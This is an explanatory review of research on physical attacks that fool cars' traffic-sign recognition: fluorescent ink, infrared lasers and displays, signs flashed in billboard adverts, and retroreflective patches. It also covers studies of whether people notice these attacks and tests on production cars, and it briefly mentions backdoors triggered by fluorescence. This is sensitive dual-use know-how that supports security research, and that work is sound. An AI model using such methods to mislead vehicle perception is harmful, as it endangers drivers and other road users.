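The main study is *The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. An earlier version, *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes the tests in detail and reports the same headline success rate of 98.31% in low light. The team simulated the ink's glow as semi-transparent coloured circles on a picture of a sign. They then chose the circles' position, size and colour using particle swarm optimisation, which gradually moves a group of candidate designs towards the best ones found so far. This search needs the model's confidence scores but no access to its internals.

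In the outdoor tests, a Tesla Model Y's cameras filmed treated signs on a closed road, with an ultraviolet lamp 2 metres from the sign. A separate computer ran research models on the video, so the results do not show how Tesla's own software would respond. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack worked. Each range covers two detectors for the first two goals and four classifiers for the third.

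| Light on the sign | False stop sign on a blank plate | Real sign missed | Real sign misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.3% to 98.7% | 87.8% to 91.6% | 98.9% to 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 88.3% to 95.2% | 64.9% to 69.2% | 92.2% to 94.3% |
| 3,000 lux | 83.4% to 89.6% | 25.9% to 31.5% | 74.6% to 84.1% |

Daylight weakens the attack because the glow adds less to a sign that is already bright. Yuan and colleagues tested at no more than 3,000 lux, which is typical of a dull day, although they write that false signs work even in clear daylight. Ma's team measured about 18,000 lux when it tested printed posters in sunshine.

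The false stop sign also needs a blank sign plate, on which the ink forms a simple glowing border. The team suggests that detectors respond strongly to outlines on an empty sign. The project page for *The Fluorescent Veil* says that drivers notice nothing wrong when this happens, which is a strong claim given that the glow is bright enough for a detector to find.

The attacks succeeded less often as the car moved faster. On YOLOv3, the false stop sign worked in 98% of frames when the car was stationary and 83% at 15 km/h. On Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 91% to 77%. The four classifiers misread real signs in 83% to 97% of frames at 15 km/h.

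The team also switched the lamp on only as one chosen vehicle passed. The classifier read the sign correctly before and after, but mostly misread it while that vehicle approached. Some of the failures came at the start, when the vehicle was furthest away and reading the sign mattered most.

Over five days on a sign, the ink became slightly visible, although the team says that people in passing vehicles still could not see it. The lamp must stand fairly close to the sign. The team attributes this to air absorbing and scattering ultraviolet light, but over a few metres the spread of the beam probably matters more.

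Two later papers, *FIGhost* (2026) and *FRBAT*, instead use fluorescence to activate a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker has trained into a model. The glow then only has to be recognisable to the model, but the attacker must first tamper with a car maker's recognition model or its training data, which is much harder than painting a sign.

### Why infrared light appears in some camera images

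The human eye cannot see light with a wavelength beyond about 760 nanometres, just past deep red, but camera sensors respond up to about 1,000 nanometres. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, a review of attacks on car cameras, that a sensor's light-sensitive elements cannot tell colours apart, so a grid of tiny colour filters covers them. These filters let some infrared through, and the camera records it as a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange.

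An infrared pattern on a sign can therefore change the camera's picture while the driver sees an unaltered sign. This is the only method in this section that keeps the pattern invisible to the driver during the attack.

Most ordinary cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but researchers disagree about how many car cameras do. Yuan and colleagues cite reports that most commercial cameras have one, and conclude that car makers can easily counter infrared attacks. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) argue that the cameras in most modern vehicles lack the filter, because infrared sensitivity helps them see in the dark. Their examples are the Tesla Model 3 and systems from Mobileye and Mercedes. Both claims could be true, since "commercial cameras" covers far more than car cameras. Manufacturers rarely publish this detail,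 so nobody outside the industry can say what share of cars on the road is exposed.

### Infrared laser reflections

*Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known infrared attack on signs. Earlier attacks often shone light at the camera, which meant following a moving car. Here the researchers aimed an infrared laser at the sign, which stays still, and the camera picked up the reflection. The laser light scatters off the sign's slightly rough surface and produces a grainy round spot in the image.

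The team photographed such spots at different sizes and brightnesses, interpolated between the photographs by computer, and searched for the combination that most reduced a model's confidence in the true sign. Tsuruoka's team later used the same search algorithm for retroreflective patches.

Indoors, optimised spots made every model fail in every trial. Random spots succeeded in only 0% to 20% of trials on stop signs, but in 10% to 100% on speed limit signs, depending on the model. Almost any bright spot on a speed limit sign was therefore enough to make some models fail.

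Outdoors, the team drove towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. Two classifiers misread the speed limit sign in at least 99% of frames, by day and at night. One classifier misread the stop sign in 91% to 100% of frames, and another in 80% to 99%.

The daytime tests took place in about 980 lux, which is dim for daylight, and the laser stood only 1.5 metres from the sign. The paper's longest range, 25 metres, comes from a stationary test of one classifier with a speed limit sign. Sato and colleagues doubt that the attack would work in strong sunshine without a laser in the most hazardous safety class.

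The results for stop signs also depended heavily on the model. Spots optimised on a small classifier always fooled three larger designs when the sign was a speed limit, but never fooled two of them when it was a stop sign. A version of YOLOv3 failed in every trial at 6 metres, the distance the team had optimised the attack for, and in none at 4, 5 or 7 metres. The team suggests that the spot's colour stands out less against red than against white.

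The attacker also has little control over the false reading. In the night drives past speed limit signs, the label the simulation predicted appeared in at most 31% of frames, and in some runs it never appeared. Zimmer and colleagues addressed this by shining an ordinary infrared lamp through a pattern, so that the light forms many small squares instead of one spot. They report that this can produce a chosen false label, with success rates of up to 100% and tests in a vehicle at up to 30 km/h. That makes the infrared threat more serious, because a stop sign read as a particular speed limit is more dangerous than one the system fails to read.

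### An infrared display tested on 12 models

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) describes a display placed in front of a sign. A spinning blade carries infrared lights, and the camera records their path as a solid disc or as separate sectors. Advertising displays use the same effect, called persistence of vision, with visible light.

The camera records the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts at least one full turn of the blade:

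$$t_{\text{exp}} \ge \frac{1}{f_{\text{rot}}}$$

Here t_exp is the exposure time and f_rot is the number of turns per second. At 50 turns a second, the exposure must last at least 20 milliseconds, which is plausible after dark. In bright daylight a camera might use a 1-millisecond exposure, so the blade would have to turn 1,000 times a second. The team therefore limits the attack to dawn, dusk and night, and ran its other static tests indoors.

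The team used two classifiers trained on German signs to choose the position, then tested ten other models, including two detectors, on the recorded images. The table shows how many of the ten misread or missed the sign in at least 90% of frames when the 30 cm wide display showed a full disc. Only five of the ten models could recognise the speed limit sign.

| Distance | Stop sign (10 models) | 30 km/h sign (5 models) |
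|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0 | 4 |
| 10 m | 4 | 5 |
| 15 m | 8 | 5 |
| 20 m | 8 | 5 |

At 5 metres, no model got the stop sign wrong in more than 9% of frames, but recognising the sign that late would not help a car much. Stopping from 50 km/h within 5 metres would take a deceleration of 19 m/s², about twice what tyres can normally provide on a dry road.

Two models largely resisted the stop sign attack. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in every frame with the full disc, at all four distances, although the version with two sectors defeated it at 20 metres. ConvNeXt base, a large classifier trained on German signs, failed in at most 22% of frames. One of the eight successful attacks at long range is doubtful, because the model attacked also made errors with the lights switched off. For the others, Kühr and colleagues found few or no such errors, so the infrared light caused the failures rather than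 the hardware in front of the sign.

The attack may have worked partly because the team's camera recorded infrared as magenta. When the team repeated the stop sign test with visible lights, magenta discs caused errors in every frame at all distances, while red ones caused none at 5 metres. The attack might therefore work less well on a camera that records infrared as red, at least with a stop sign.

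In a small driving test in an indoor car park, a car approached a speed limit sign five times from 30 metres at no more than 10 km/h, with a smaller display attached to the sign. Five of the seven models misread the sign in 59% to 98% of frames on each drive, and the other two in 23% to 64%. When the team fitted an infrared filter to the same type of camera, the display no longer appeared in the picture and two classifiers read every image correctly.

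### Signs that flash up in an electronic advert

A camera system analyses a whole frame many times a second, whereas a driver looks at one thing at a time. The system can therefore detect a sign that appears for a fraction of a second even if the driver misses it. *Phantom of the ADAS* calls such signs "phantoms" (an ADAS is an advanced driver-assistance system).

The idea began with projectors. In *MobilBye* (2019), a drone projected a 90 km/h sign in a street with a 30 km/h limit, and the test car's driver-assistance unit, a Mobileye 630, displayed 90. The team also projected 21 unusual limits. The unit ignored 15, but displayed 69 as 60, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. A system with a fixed list of speed limits would behave this way if it could also reject some inputs.

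*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) moved the signs to digital billboards. The attacker would break into an internet-connected billboard and add a road sign to a few frames of an advert. According to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, the researchers also wrote an algorithm to find the parts of each frame that viewers were least likely to notice.

A short follow-up by the same group, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, describes one test on a campus road. The team put a stop sign in nine consecutive frames (half a second) of a fast-food advert and played the advert on a 42-inch television in the middle of the road. A Tesla Model X driving on Autopilot stopped in the road. A billboard would normally be in a less prominent position, and the paper gives no success rate over repeated drives.

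The papers describe phantoms that last "a few milliseconds", but those in the published successes lasted much longer. TechSpot's *Researchers show how hacked billboards could force Tesla's autopilot into a collision* gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye unit. A driver looking at the screen could see a sign shown for that long, so the attack depends on the driver looking elsewhere or dismissing what appeared.

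The camera reads a phantom correctly, as it does a lenticular print, but the system mistakes a picture of a sign for a real one, as a Tesla did with the stop sign printed on a billboard. Depth sensors should in principle reveal that a picture of a pedestrian or a car is flat. The Model X had such sensors, but Nassi and colleagues conclude that it relied on the camera when their readings conflicted.

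Tesla has since changed both its hardware and its software, so the 2020 result is evidence about an older car. Recent Teslas rely on cameras alone, as Zimmer and colleagues point out. This removes a possible check from other sensors, although that check did not prevent the stop in the test. Research has also moved away from hacked screens. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hides signs in printed adverts, where they are always visible and cannot escape notice by appearing only briefly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) projects false lane lines instead of signs, for eight seconds and without trying to hide them from people.

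### What triggers each effect

The next table compares these methods with lenticular prints and retroreflective patches. In the last column, a "crafted pattern" is a shape whose position or design was optimised to make a model fail.

| Medium | Trigger | Equipment or person nearby | When it works | What a bystander sees | Real sign or crafted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenticular print | Viewing angle | Neither | Only if driver and camera view the sign from sufficiently different angles | One of two pictures, depending on position | Real sign |
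| Retroreflective patch | The car's own headlights | Neither | Dusk, darkness and tunnels | By day, a patch in the sign's colour | Crafted pattern |
| Fluorescent ink | Ultraviolet lamp | Lamp near the sign or in a nearby vehicle | Best in dim light | Almost clear ink, then a coloured glow | Crafted pattern |
| Infrared laser | Switching on the laser | Laser within sight of the sign | Night or weak daylight, with an unfiltered camera | An unchanged sign | Crafted pattern |
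| Infrared display | Switching on the lights | Device on or in front of the sign | Dim light, with an unfiltered camera | A spinning blade, nearly transparent | Crafted pattern |
| Flashed sign | A few altered frames of an advert | Only the billboard | Whenever the screen is legible | A sign for up to half a second | Real sign |

Only the retroreflective patches of Tsuruoka and colleagues are triggered by the victim's own car, so the attacker needs no power supply and can be far away. However, the patch stays on the sign as evidence. A laser leaves nothing on the sign, but somebody must install it within sight of the sign, where it may be discovered.

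Timing also matters when an attacker targets a single car. If the car uses spatial memorization, a hiding attack would have to start while the car was still far away, where the fluorescent patch was weakest and from where no moving test of the laser has started. The same memory helps an attack that flashes a false sign in an advert, because the car could store the sign and keep acting on it after the advert has returned to normal.

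## Whether people notice: what the user studies measured

Nearly every paper on these attacks calls its objects stealthy, which can mean that people do not mistake the object for a traffic sign, that they find it ordinary and so have no reason to suspect it, or that they do not notice it while driving. An object can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A perfect copy of a stop sign looks ordinary, but people would take it for a sign. A garish poster catches the eye even though it is clearly not a sign.

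An attacker who puts a patch or ink on a real sign needs people to keep reading the sign correctly while the camera system does not.

It is easy to conflate not noticing an attack with noticing it but not suspecting it. *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues, 2024) studied bright gaps in a shadow that a car mistakes for lane markings. It counts an attack as stealthy if the driver cannot perceive it or does not immediately identify it as malicious. An attack would therefore count as stealthy even if the driver saw the odd strips of light but thought nothing of them. In the paper's experiment with human subjects, average stealthiness was 83.6%, but the attacks involved lane markings rather than signs.

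The closest any study came to testing sign attacks on people while they drove was an online survey. In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) asked 100 American car owners about still images and a short driving video. The table shows which claims each team tested on people.

| Study | What people saw | Not taken for a sign | Ordinary | Unnoticed while driving |
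|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Generated pictures | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Tsuruoka and colleagues | Photographs of patched stop signs | Does not apply | Tested | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stills and a video of an altered stop sign | Does not apply | Not tested | Tested indirectly |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Nothing | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### Sixty photographs of patched and normal signs

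Tsuruoka and colleagues recruited 50 paid participants through the online service Prolific and kept the answers of 37. Each person rated 60 photographs on a computer screen. The photographs showed five versions of the sign: a normal one, one with a retroreflective patch built for a single-stage system, one with a patch built for a classifier, and two with older sticker designs by Eykholt's team. The researchers photographed each version by day and at night, from a driver's and a pedestrian's position, at 10, 15 and 20 metres.

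Participants responded to the statement "This traffic sign appears natural" on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so a low score is good for the attacker. The day and night rows below are averages of the published scores.

| Photographs | Normal sign | Patch for single-stage system | Patch for classifier | 2018 stickers | 2017 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.81 | 1.94 | 2.04 | 3.69 | 4.19 |
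| Day | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 3.96 | 4.11 |
| Night | 1.77 | 2.02 | 2.14 | 3.43 | 4.26 |
| Night, driver's view, 10 m | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 3.68 | 4.47 |
| Night, driver's view, 15 m | 1.82 | 1.82 | 2.18 | 3.65 | 4.18 |
| Night, driver's view, 20 m | 1.76 | 2.21 | 2.82 | 1.94 | 3.97 |

By day, the patched signs scored within 0.1 of the normal sign. This is good evidence that a patch in the sign's own colour looks ordinary from 10 metres or more. At night the gap grew to between 0.25 and 0.37, which is still small compared with the gap for the stickers.

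The exception is the driver's view at night from 20 metres, where the classifier patch scored 2.82, close to the neutral midpoint of 3. Both patches looked less natural there than the 2018 stickers, which scored 1.94. The team explains that the stickers were nearly invisible at that distance, while the patch still reflected strongly.

This exception matters more than its share of the average suggests, because the attack has to work in the driver's view at night. In that view, the classifier patch looked less natural at each greater distance, whereas the other signs generally looked more natural with distance. The photographs were taken from no farther than 20 metres, but the patches disrupted recognition most reliably beyond 35 metres. Nobody has asked people to rate a patch from that far away. A brighter reflection could make the patch more conspicuous, or the sign could be too small for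 anyone to care about the patch.

Pedestrians' ratings followed the opposite pattern. At night from 10 metres, the patches scored 2.18 and 2.24, compared with 1.71 for the normal sign, and the gap shrank with distance. The study reports the camera's position but not the headlamp's, so it is unclear how much reflected light a pedestrian would have seen.

### How far to trust the ratings

Each score for a given view comes from one photograph, so its exposure or angle could have affected the score. The paper does not report how much participants disagreed. If individual ratings typically varied by about one point, the average of 37 people's ratings would have a standard error of about 0.16. The daytime gaps would then be too small to distinguish from chance, but chance variation among the raters would be unlikely to explain the gap of 1.06 at 20 metres.

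The attention check may have favoured the attack. Participants had to identify unnatural elements in a photograph of a normal sign, where the right answer was presumably that there were none, and the team excluded those who answered wrongly. Most of the 13 people excluded failed this check, and some may have been careful viewers who were quick to suspect a sign. Removing them would lower the scores of both normal and patched signs.

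The stickers also make an easy comparison because they do not match the colour of the sign, so almost any red patch on a red sign should look more natural by day. Two-fifths of the photographs showed stickers, so participants may have judged the subtler patches leniently by contrast. The comparison with the normal sign is more informative. The paper's claim of at least 1.9 times the stealthiness of earlier patches holds for one patch (3.69 divided by 1.94) but not for the other (3.69 divided by 2.04, or 1.8). Such ratios mean little anyway on a scale that starts at 1.

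A screen cannot reproduce the brightness of a headlamp's reflection. The camera clipped the brightest colours, and a monitor's white is far dimmer than retroreflective sheeting in a full beam. A driver might find the real patch more dazzling than the photograph suggests.

Participants did not have to say what the sign meant, so the study does not show whether a driver reads a stop sign with a bright rectangle across it as quickly as an ordinary one.

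### Pictures that look ordinary often look like signs

Ma and colleagues separated two of the claims by asking 121 people whether there was a real sign of the given type in the image and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. The second question avoids words such as "malicious" or "tampered", which could have made people suspicious.

The next table gives the answers. Its last column is the largest possible share of answers in which the person both saw no real sign and found the picture ordinary, as the attacker wants. This figure assumes that the same people answered both questions about the same pictures.

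| Picture | Saw a real sign | Likely in daily life | Most that could meet both aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 90% | Not reported | Does not apply |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% | 41% |
| Earlier diffusion attack, without the word STOP | 26% | 18% | 18% |
| Earlier diffusion attack, with the word STOP | 68% | 63% | 32% |
| Zhao and colleagues, optimised pixels | 21% | 12% | 12% |

The two versions of the earlier diffusion attack show the trade-off between looking ordinary and not being seen as a stop sign. With the word STOP, 63% of people found the pictures ordinary, but 68% saw a real stop sign. Without the word, only 26% saw a sign, but the share who found the pictures ordinary fell to 18%. A red octagon beside a road looks like a mistake without the word STOP, so the features that make the object look ordinary are largely the same ones that make it a sign.

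DiffSign reduces this conflict but does not remove it. It makes the picture look like something else, such as a panda, so that people can take it for street art. Even so, 59% of participants did not think its pictures were likely in daily life. The paper reports this answer separately from whether participants saw a sign, so the share who saw no sign and also found the picture ordinary could be as low as 20%.

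The word "real" also makes the first question somewhat ambiguous. Someone who recognised a stop sign but thought it was a fake or a joke could honestly answer no. For a driver deciding whether to brake, recognising the design may matter more than believing the sign is genuine.

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues showed 100 people pictures that each lacked one feature of a stop sign. People recognised a stop sign in 28% of the pictures without its colour and 37% of those without its usual pattern. The figure was still 16% when the prompt used to make the picture left out every feature. Part of the 21% for DiffSign may therefore reflect guesses, or answers suggested by a question that mentions a sign.

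The share also depends on who answers and what they see. For real stop signs, it was 90% here but only 65% in the survey by Sato's team, from which Ma's team took its first question. A difference of a few percentage points between attacks in separate surveys means little.

### Why a pixel norm cannot stand in for people

Sitawarin and colleagues wrote that the changes to their 2018 logos were "generally not very visible to humans", but they relied on the norm, a measure of the change's size, instead of asking people. Few people would see a change with the logos' average norm of 34.89 if it were spread evenly over the picture, but turning 12 of the 1,024 pixels from black to white gives almost the same norm. On a sign 76 cm across, those 12 pixels could form a solid block of about 7 by 10 cm, which anyone could see.

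The norm weights every pixel equally, so a grey smudge across the background can have the same norm as a stroke that turns a 3 into an 8, even though the stroke changes the sign's meaning. The optimiser also measures the change at 32 by 32 pixels, whereas people see the enlarged print. The team gave no norm for the custom signs.

More elaborate similarity measures can also differ from people's judgments. Tsuruoka and colleagues compared altered stop signs with a normal one using SSIM, which mainly reflects brightness and contrast, and LPIPS, which compares features extracted by a neural network. They scaled both so that 1 means identical. The patched signs scored 0.60 and 0.59 on SSIM, and the stickered signs scored 0.47 and 0.50. The patched signs' scores were closer to those of the stickered signs than to a normal sign's score of 1, yet people rated the patched signs almost as natural as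 a normal sign.

LPIPS matched the ratings better, at 0.91 for both patches and 0.76 for both sticker designs. However, it did not distinguish between the two sticker designs, and SSIM ranked them in the opposite order from the participants.

The fluorescent patch appears not to have been tested on people. Yuan and colleagues say on their project page that drivers notice nothing wrong, but they mention no participants or method. In the captions, they say that the driver detects no anomaly before the lamp comes on. Once the ink glows on a real sign, they say only that the driver can still see the word STOP or the number 40. A driver who can read the sign could still wonder why it is glowing.

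### What people mentioned after watching a drive

In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, what people reported depended heavily on the task. Participants first judged still images of two stop signs, one normal and one covered in a pattern optimised to fool a detector. They agreed much less strongly that the altered image showed a stop sign, so they could clearly tell the two apart.

The researchers then asked participants to imagine supervising a self-driving car, and showed 57 of them an 11-second simulated drive. The car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it near a junction. When asked what had happened, only three people mentioned a problem with the sign, and 54 answered that the car had stopped at it. Everyone in this group passed the check question about which sign had appeared, so they had evidently recognised the stop sign.

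These people had studied a picture of an altered stop sign minutes earlier, which should have made them more alert than ordinary drivers, so the low count is striking. But the question was open-ended, and some of the 54 who did not report the alteration may have noticed it without thinking it worth mentioning. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the sign's size and angle in the video may have hidden the pattern, and recommend repeating the test in a driving simulator.

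People who notice something odd do not always suspect an attack. The other 43 participants watched a car cross a dirty-looking patch designed to mislead its lane detection, then swerve into a truck. More than half mentioned the state of the road, but several took the patch for ice or water. A driver who sees a bright rectangle on a stop sign could likewise mistake it for a repair or a reflection.

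Noticing an altered sign does not always lead a driver to take control. On average, participants leaned towards agreeing that a car's AI would still recognise the altered stop sign. They were less sure of the AI than of human drivers, but a driver who expects the AI to recognise the sign has little reason to brake before the car makes a mistake.

### Drivers, road crews and police

People rating still images look at one sign on a bright screen, with no traffic to watch. A car at 50 km/h goes from 50 to 10 metres before a sign in about three seconds, and the driver looks at the sign for only part of that time. If participants with time to study a daytime photograph see nothing unnatural, a passing driver is unlikely to notice anything either. The older stickers' high scores show that people dislike them when asked, but drivers may still not notice them.

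The ratings are a weaker guide to what drivers notice at night, because a sudden bright reflection might make drivers glance at a sign they would otherwise have ignored. A simulator could test this only if its display were bright enough to imitate the reflection. A drive on a closed road would not depend on a display, and researchers could ask people afterwards what they remembered, without mentioning signs beforehand.

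The ratings are weaker evidence of whether road crews would notice a patch. A crew member may know how the sign should look and stand within arm's reach of it, whereas the nearest photographs were taken from 10 metres away. Up close, the edge of a patch or a slight difference in texture could reveal it. A crew checking signs by headlight would also see the patch while it was active. The daytime scores show only that someone passing at a distance would have little reason to report the sign.

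Police are more likely to examine a sign after a crash or complaint, when they already suspect a fault. It then matters little whether the sign looks natural to an unsuspecting viewer, and a torch held beside the eye would reveal a retroreflective patch. A generated picture on a billboard is harder to judge, because an officer might see it clearly and still find nothing wrong. None of these studies tested road workers or police officers as a group, or asked participants to search for tampering.

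## What happens in production cars

An altered sign that nobody notices is still harmless if a car's software reads it correctly. Most of the tests above used research models, and success on those models has not reliably predicted success on production cars. Wang and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks on four models of car from 2023 and 2024, and in most of the tests the cars still read the sign correctly.

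### Thirty combinations and two successes

All three attacks put visible stickers on real signs. Eykholt's team designed the first and Zhao's team the second. The third came from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). Wang's team built one version of each attack on YOLOv5 and another on Faster R-CNN. One car could recognise only stop signs, two could recognise only speed limit signs and one could recognise both, so the six attack versions and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations.

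Wang's team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the roof of a car park in bright sunshine. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked on all three drives in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks averaged 51.6% when transferred between research models. Part of the gap arises because Wang's team counted drives, while the original papers mostly counted frames.

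How well an attack transferred between research models did not predict whether it would work on cars. The attack by Jia's team had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed on all 30 drives. The one by Eykholt's team had the lowest, 18.9%, yet one version of it fooled a car every time. Both successes were against that car's stop sign recognition, and no attack fooled its speed limit recognition.

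Jia and colleagues reported that their hiding attack fooled a new car of an unnamed model. The later failures don't contradict this, because Wang's team tested other cars and had to rebuild the attack without the original code. But those failures show that one success on one car is little evidence of how an attack will perform on others. The researchers who ran the earlier car tests also told Wang's team that they had tried each attack only once.

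Three drives per combination is a small sample. An attack that works on half of all drives would fail three times in a row about one time in eight. A few of the 28 failures, but not many, could therefore be attacks that work moderately often.

Wang's team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands. The team tested one model from each of only four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

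### How long a car remembers a sign

Wang's team suspected that the cars' memory of detected signs was protecting them from attacks. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but three of the four cars still responded to the sign after 60 seconds in every trial.

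These cars therefore use spatial memorization, which means they remember a sign's type and position until they pass it, however long that takes. This suits the way they display signs. All three cars that could read speed limits displayed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign, because the limit doesn't apply before then. The one that could also read stop signs displayed a stop sign from when it detected the sign until it had passed it.

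However, memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed. The fourth car, which recognized only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds, but the stickers still failed on all 18 drives. The only car that the stickers fooled did keep stop signs in memory. Many of the attacks probably failed simply because they did not transfer to the cars' software.

### Why memory favours false signs over hidden ones

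Suppose that a car has n separate chances to detect and store a sign as it approaches, and that an attack works with probability p at each one. A hiding attack has to work every time, because a single correct detection puts the real sign into memory. An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success on a whole drive are

$$P_{\text{hiding}} = p^n \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

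A hiding attack succeeds only if it works at every chance, so one that works 90% of the time at each of ten chances succeeds on 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of drives. The logos that Sitawarin's team altered received the false label in 52.5% of the frames in which the detector found them. If a car's software responded in the same way, the false label would appear at least once in ten chances on 1 − 0.475¹⁰, or more than 99.9%, of drives.

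| Chances per drive | Hiding, 90% per chance | Hiding, 99% per chance | Appearing, 52.5% per chance | Appearing, 5% per chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 89% | 14% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 98% | 23% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99.9% | 40% |

The number of chances depends on how quickly the car stores a sign. Wang and colleagues calculate it as

$$n = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

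where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. At 25 mph and a detection distance of 30 metres, a storage time of one second gives 2.7 chances, 0.27 seconds gives ten, and a single frame of 0.05 seconds gives 54. The 90% hiding attack would then succeed on 75%, 35% or 0.3% of drives. The experiment showed that one second is long enough for three of the cars, but nobody has measured the shortest time that would do.

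Wang's team allowed for this uncertainty by averaging over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and three common speeds. They also used a separate success rate for each stretch of the approach instead of a single p. They applied this method to the hiding and appearing attacks by Zhao's team on a research model, and the ranking reversed. The hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames, about three times the rate of the appearing attack, but its estimated success rate per drive was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing attack.

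This reversal also qualifies an argument by Jia's team, which found that appearing attacks transfer less well than hiding attacks. The team reasons that a hiding attack only has to remove the features of a real sign, whereas an appearing attack has to imitate the features of a false sign. A false sign is therefore harder to produce in any one frame, but in a car with memory the attacker may need only a few such frames.

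### When the chances are not independent

Because neighbouring frames look almost the same, an attack that works in one is likely to work in the next. If the result were the same throughout a drive, the car would in effect have one chance, and the hiding attack would succeed on 90% of drives and the logo on 52.5%. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones for ten independent chances.

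Success rates also change with distance, so for a hiding attack, the weakest stretch of the approach matters more than the average. An attack that always hides a sign along nine-tenths of the approach and never along the remaining tenth has an average success rate of 90%, but it fails on every drive if the car can store the sign in that tenth. The formula with a single p would predict success on 35% of drives.

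Memory does not help an attack that the car's software never responds to. If p is zero, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is also zero, however many chances there are. The main uncertainty about the 2018 logos is whether a production car would respond to them at all. Their 52.5% figure comes from a system that accepted any circle as a possible sign, and a detector trained to reject background might reject them in every frame.

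### Which media gain from memory and which lose

Attacks using adverts, logos and generated pictures benefit if the car sometimes detects them as signs. Flashed signs could benefit too, but those in the published tests lasted about half a second or less, shorter than any display Wang's team tried.

An attack with a lenticular print would only work if the car stored a sign even faster. By the earlier calculation, when a print switches from side to side, the driver and the camera see different pictures for only about 0.06 seconds at 50 km/h. Even if a car could store a sign in that time, the driver would see the same false picture a moment before or after.

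Patches and lights that hide a real sign are less effective when they must hide it for the whole approach, and how much less depends on the sign. Driving tests of retroreflective patches on research models measured the success rate in each 5-metre stretch between 50 and 15 metres from the sign. If the car has one independent chance to recognise the sign in each stretch, multiplying the seven rates gives an estimate for the whole approach. For the stop sign, the estimate is only 11% to 52%, depending on the model and the speed, because the patch worked less well at close range. For the speed limit sign, it is at least 94%. These estimates may be too high, because a car at the lowest speed takes 3.6 seconds to cover 5 metres and would have more than one chance in each stretch.

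The effect of an altering attack is harder to predict, because the car may store a wrong label and later detect the right one. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether a new reading replaces the old one. If it does, the driver sees the last reading made before the car passes the speed limit sign. If it doesn't, a patch that causes a wrong label only at long range could still put the wrong limit on the dashboard. Nobody has tested which rule production cars follow.

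### Retroreflective patches on two Japanese cars

Tsuruoka and colleagues tested a patched 30 km/h sign on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note. They chose this sign because the two cars and one of their own models could all read it. For each car, they made 20 passes with the patch and 20 without, starting 50 metres away and driving at 5 km/h. Both cars show a limit only after passing the sign, so each pass gave one result.

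The table adds 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true rates that fit each count reasonably well. They use the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

| Car | Recognised without the patch | Missed or misread with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 19 of 20: 95% (76% to 99%) | 12 of 20: 60% (39% to 78%) |
| Nissan e-Note | 18 of 20: 90% (70% to 97%) | 15 of 20: 75% (53% to 89%) |

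The Yaris missed one sign in 20 without the patch and 12 in 20 with it, an increase that chance cannot plausibly explain. The exact rates are much less certain. The paper's summary gives a success rate of at least 60%, but the true rate for the Yaris could be below 40%. The difference between the two cars could easily be due to chance.

The published photographs show two kinds of error. The Yaris missed the sign and kept displaying the previous limit, 50 km/h. The e-Note displayed 60 km/h, twice the real limit. The paper doesn't report how many of the e-Note's 15 errors were wrong numbers and how many were missed signs.

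Tsuruoka's team says the patch succeeded less often on the cars than on its research models because the cars store detections for a very short time. That doesn't match the minute-long memory that Wang's team measured, although that study didn't include the Yaris or the e-Note. If the two cars do store a sign until they pass it, the patch must have worked almost continuously to hide it. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, the patch must succeed 95% of the time at each chance to hide the sign on 60% of drives, and 97% of the time to hide it on 75%. The research models misread patched speed limit signs at about those rates.

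The slow speed may have made the attack less likely to succeed. At 5 km/h, the cars had 36 seconds to detect the sign, whereas at 50 km/h they would have had 3.6 seconds and fewer chances to store it. A faster car would also have fewer chances to read an unpatched sign, so a test at normal speed would need its own baseline.

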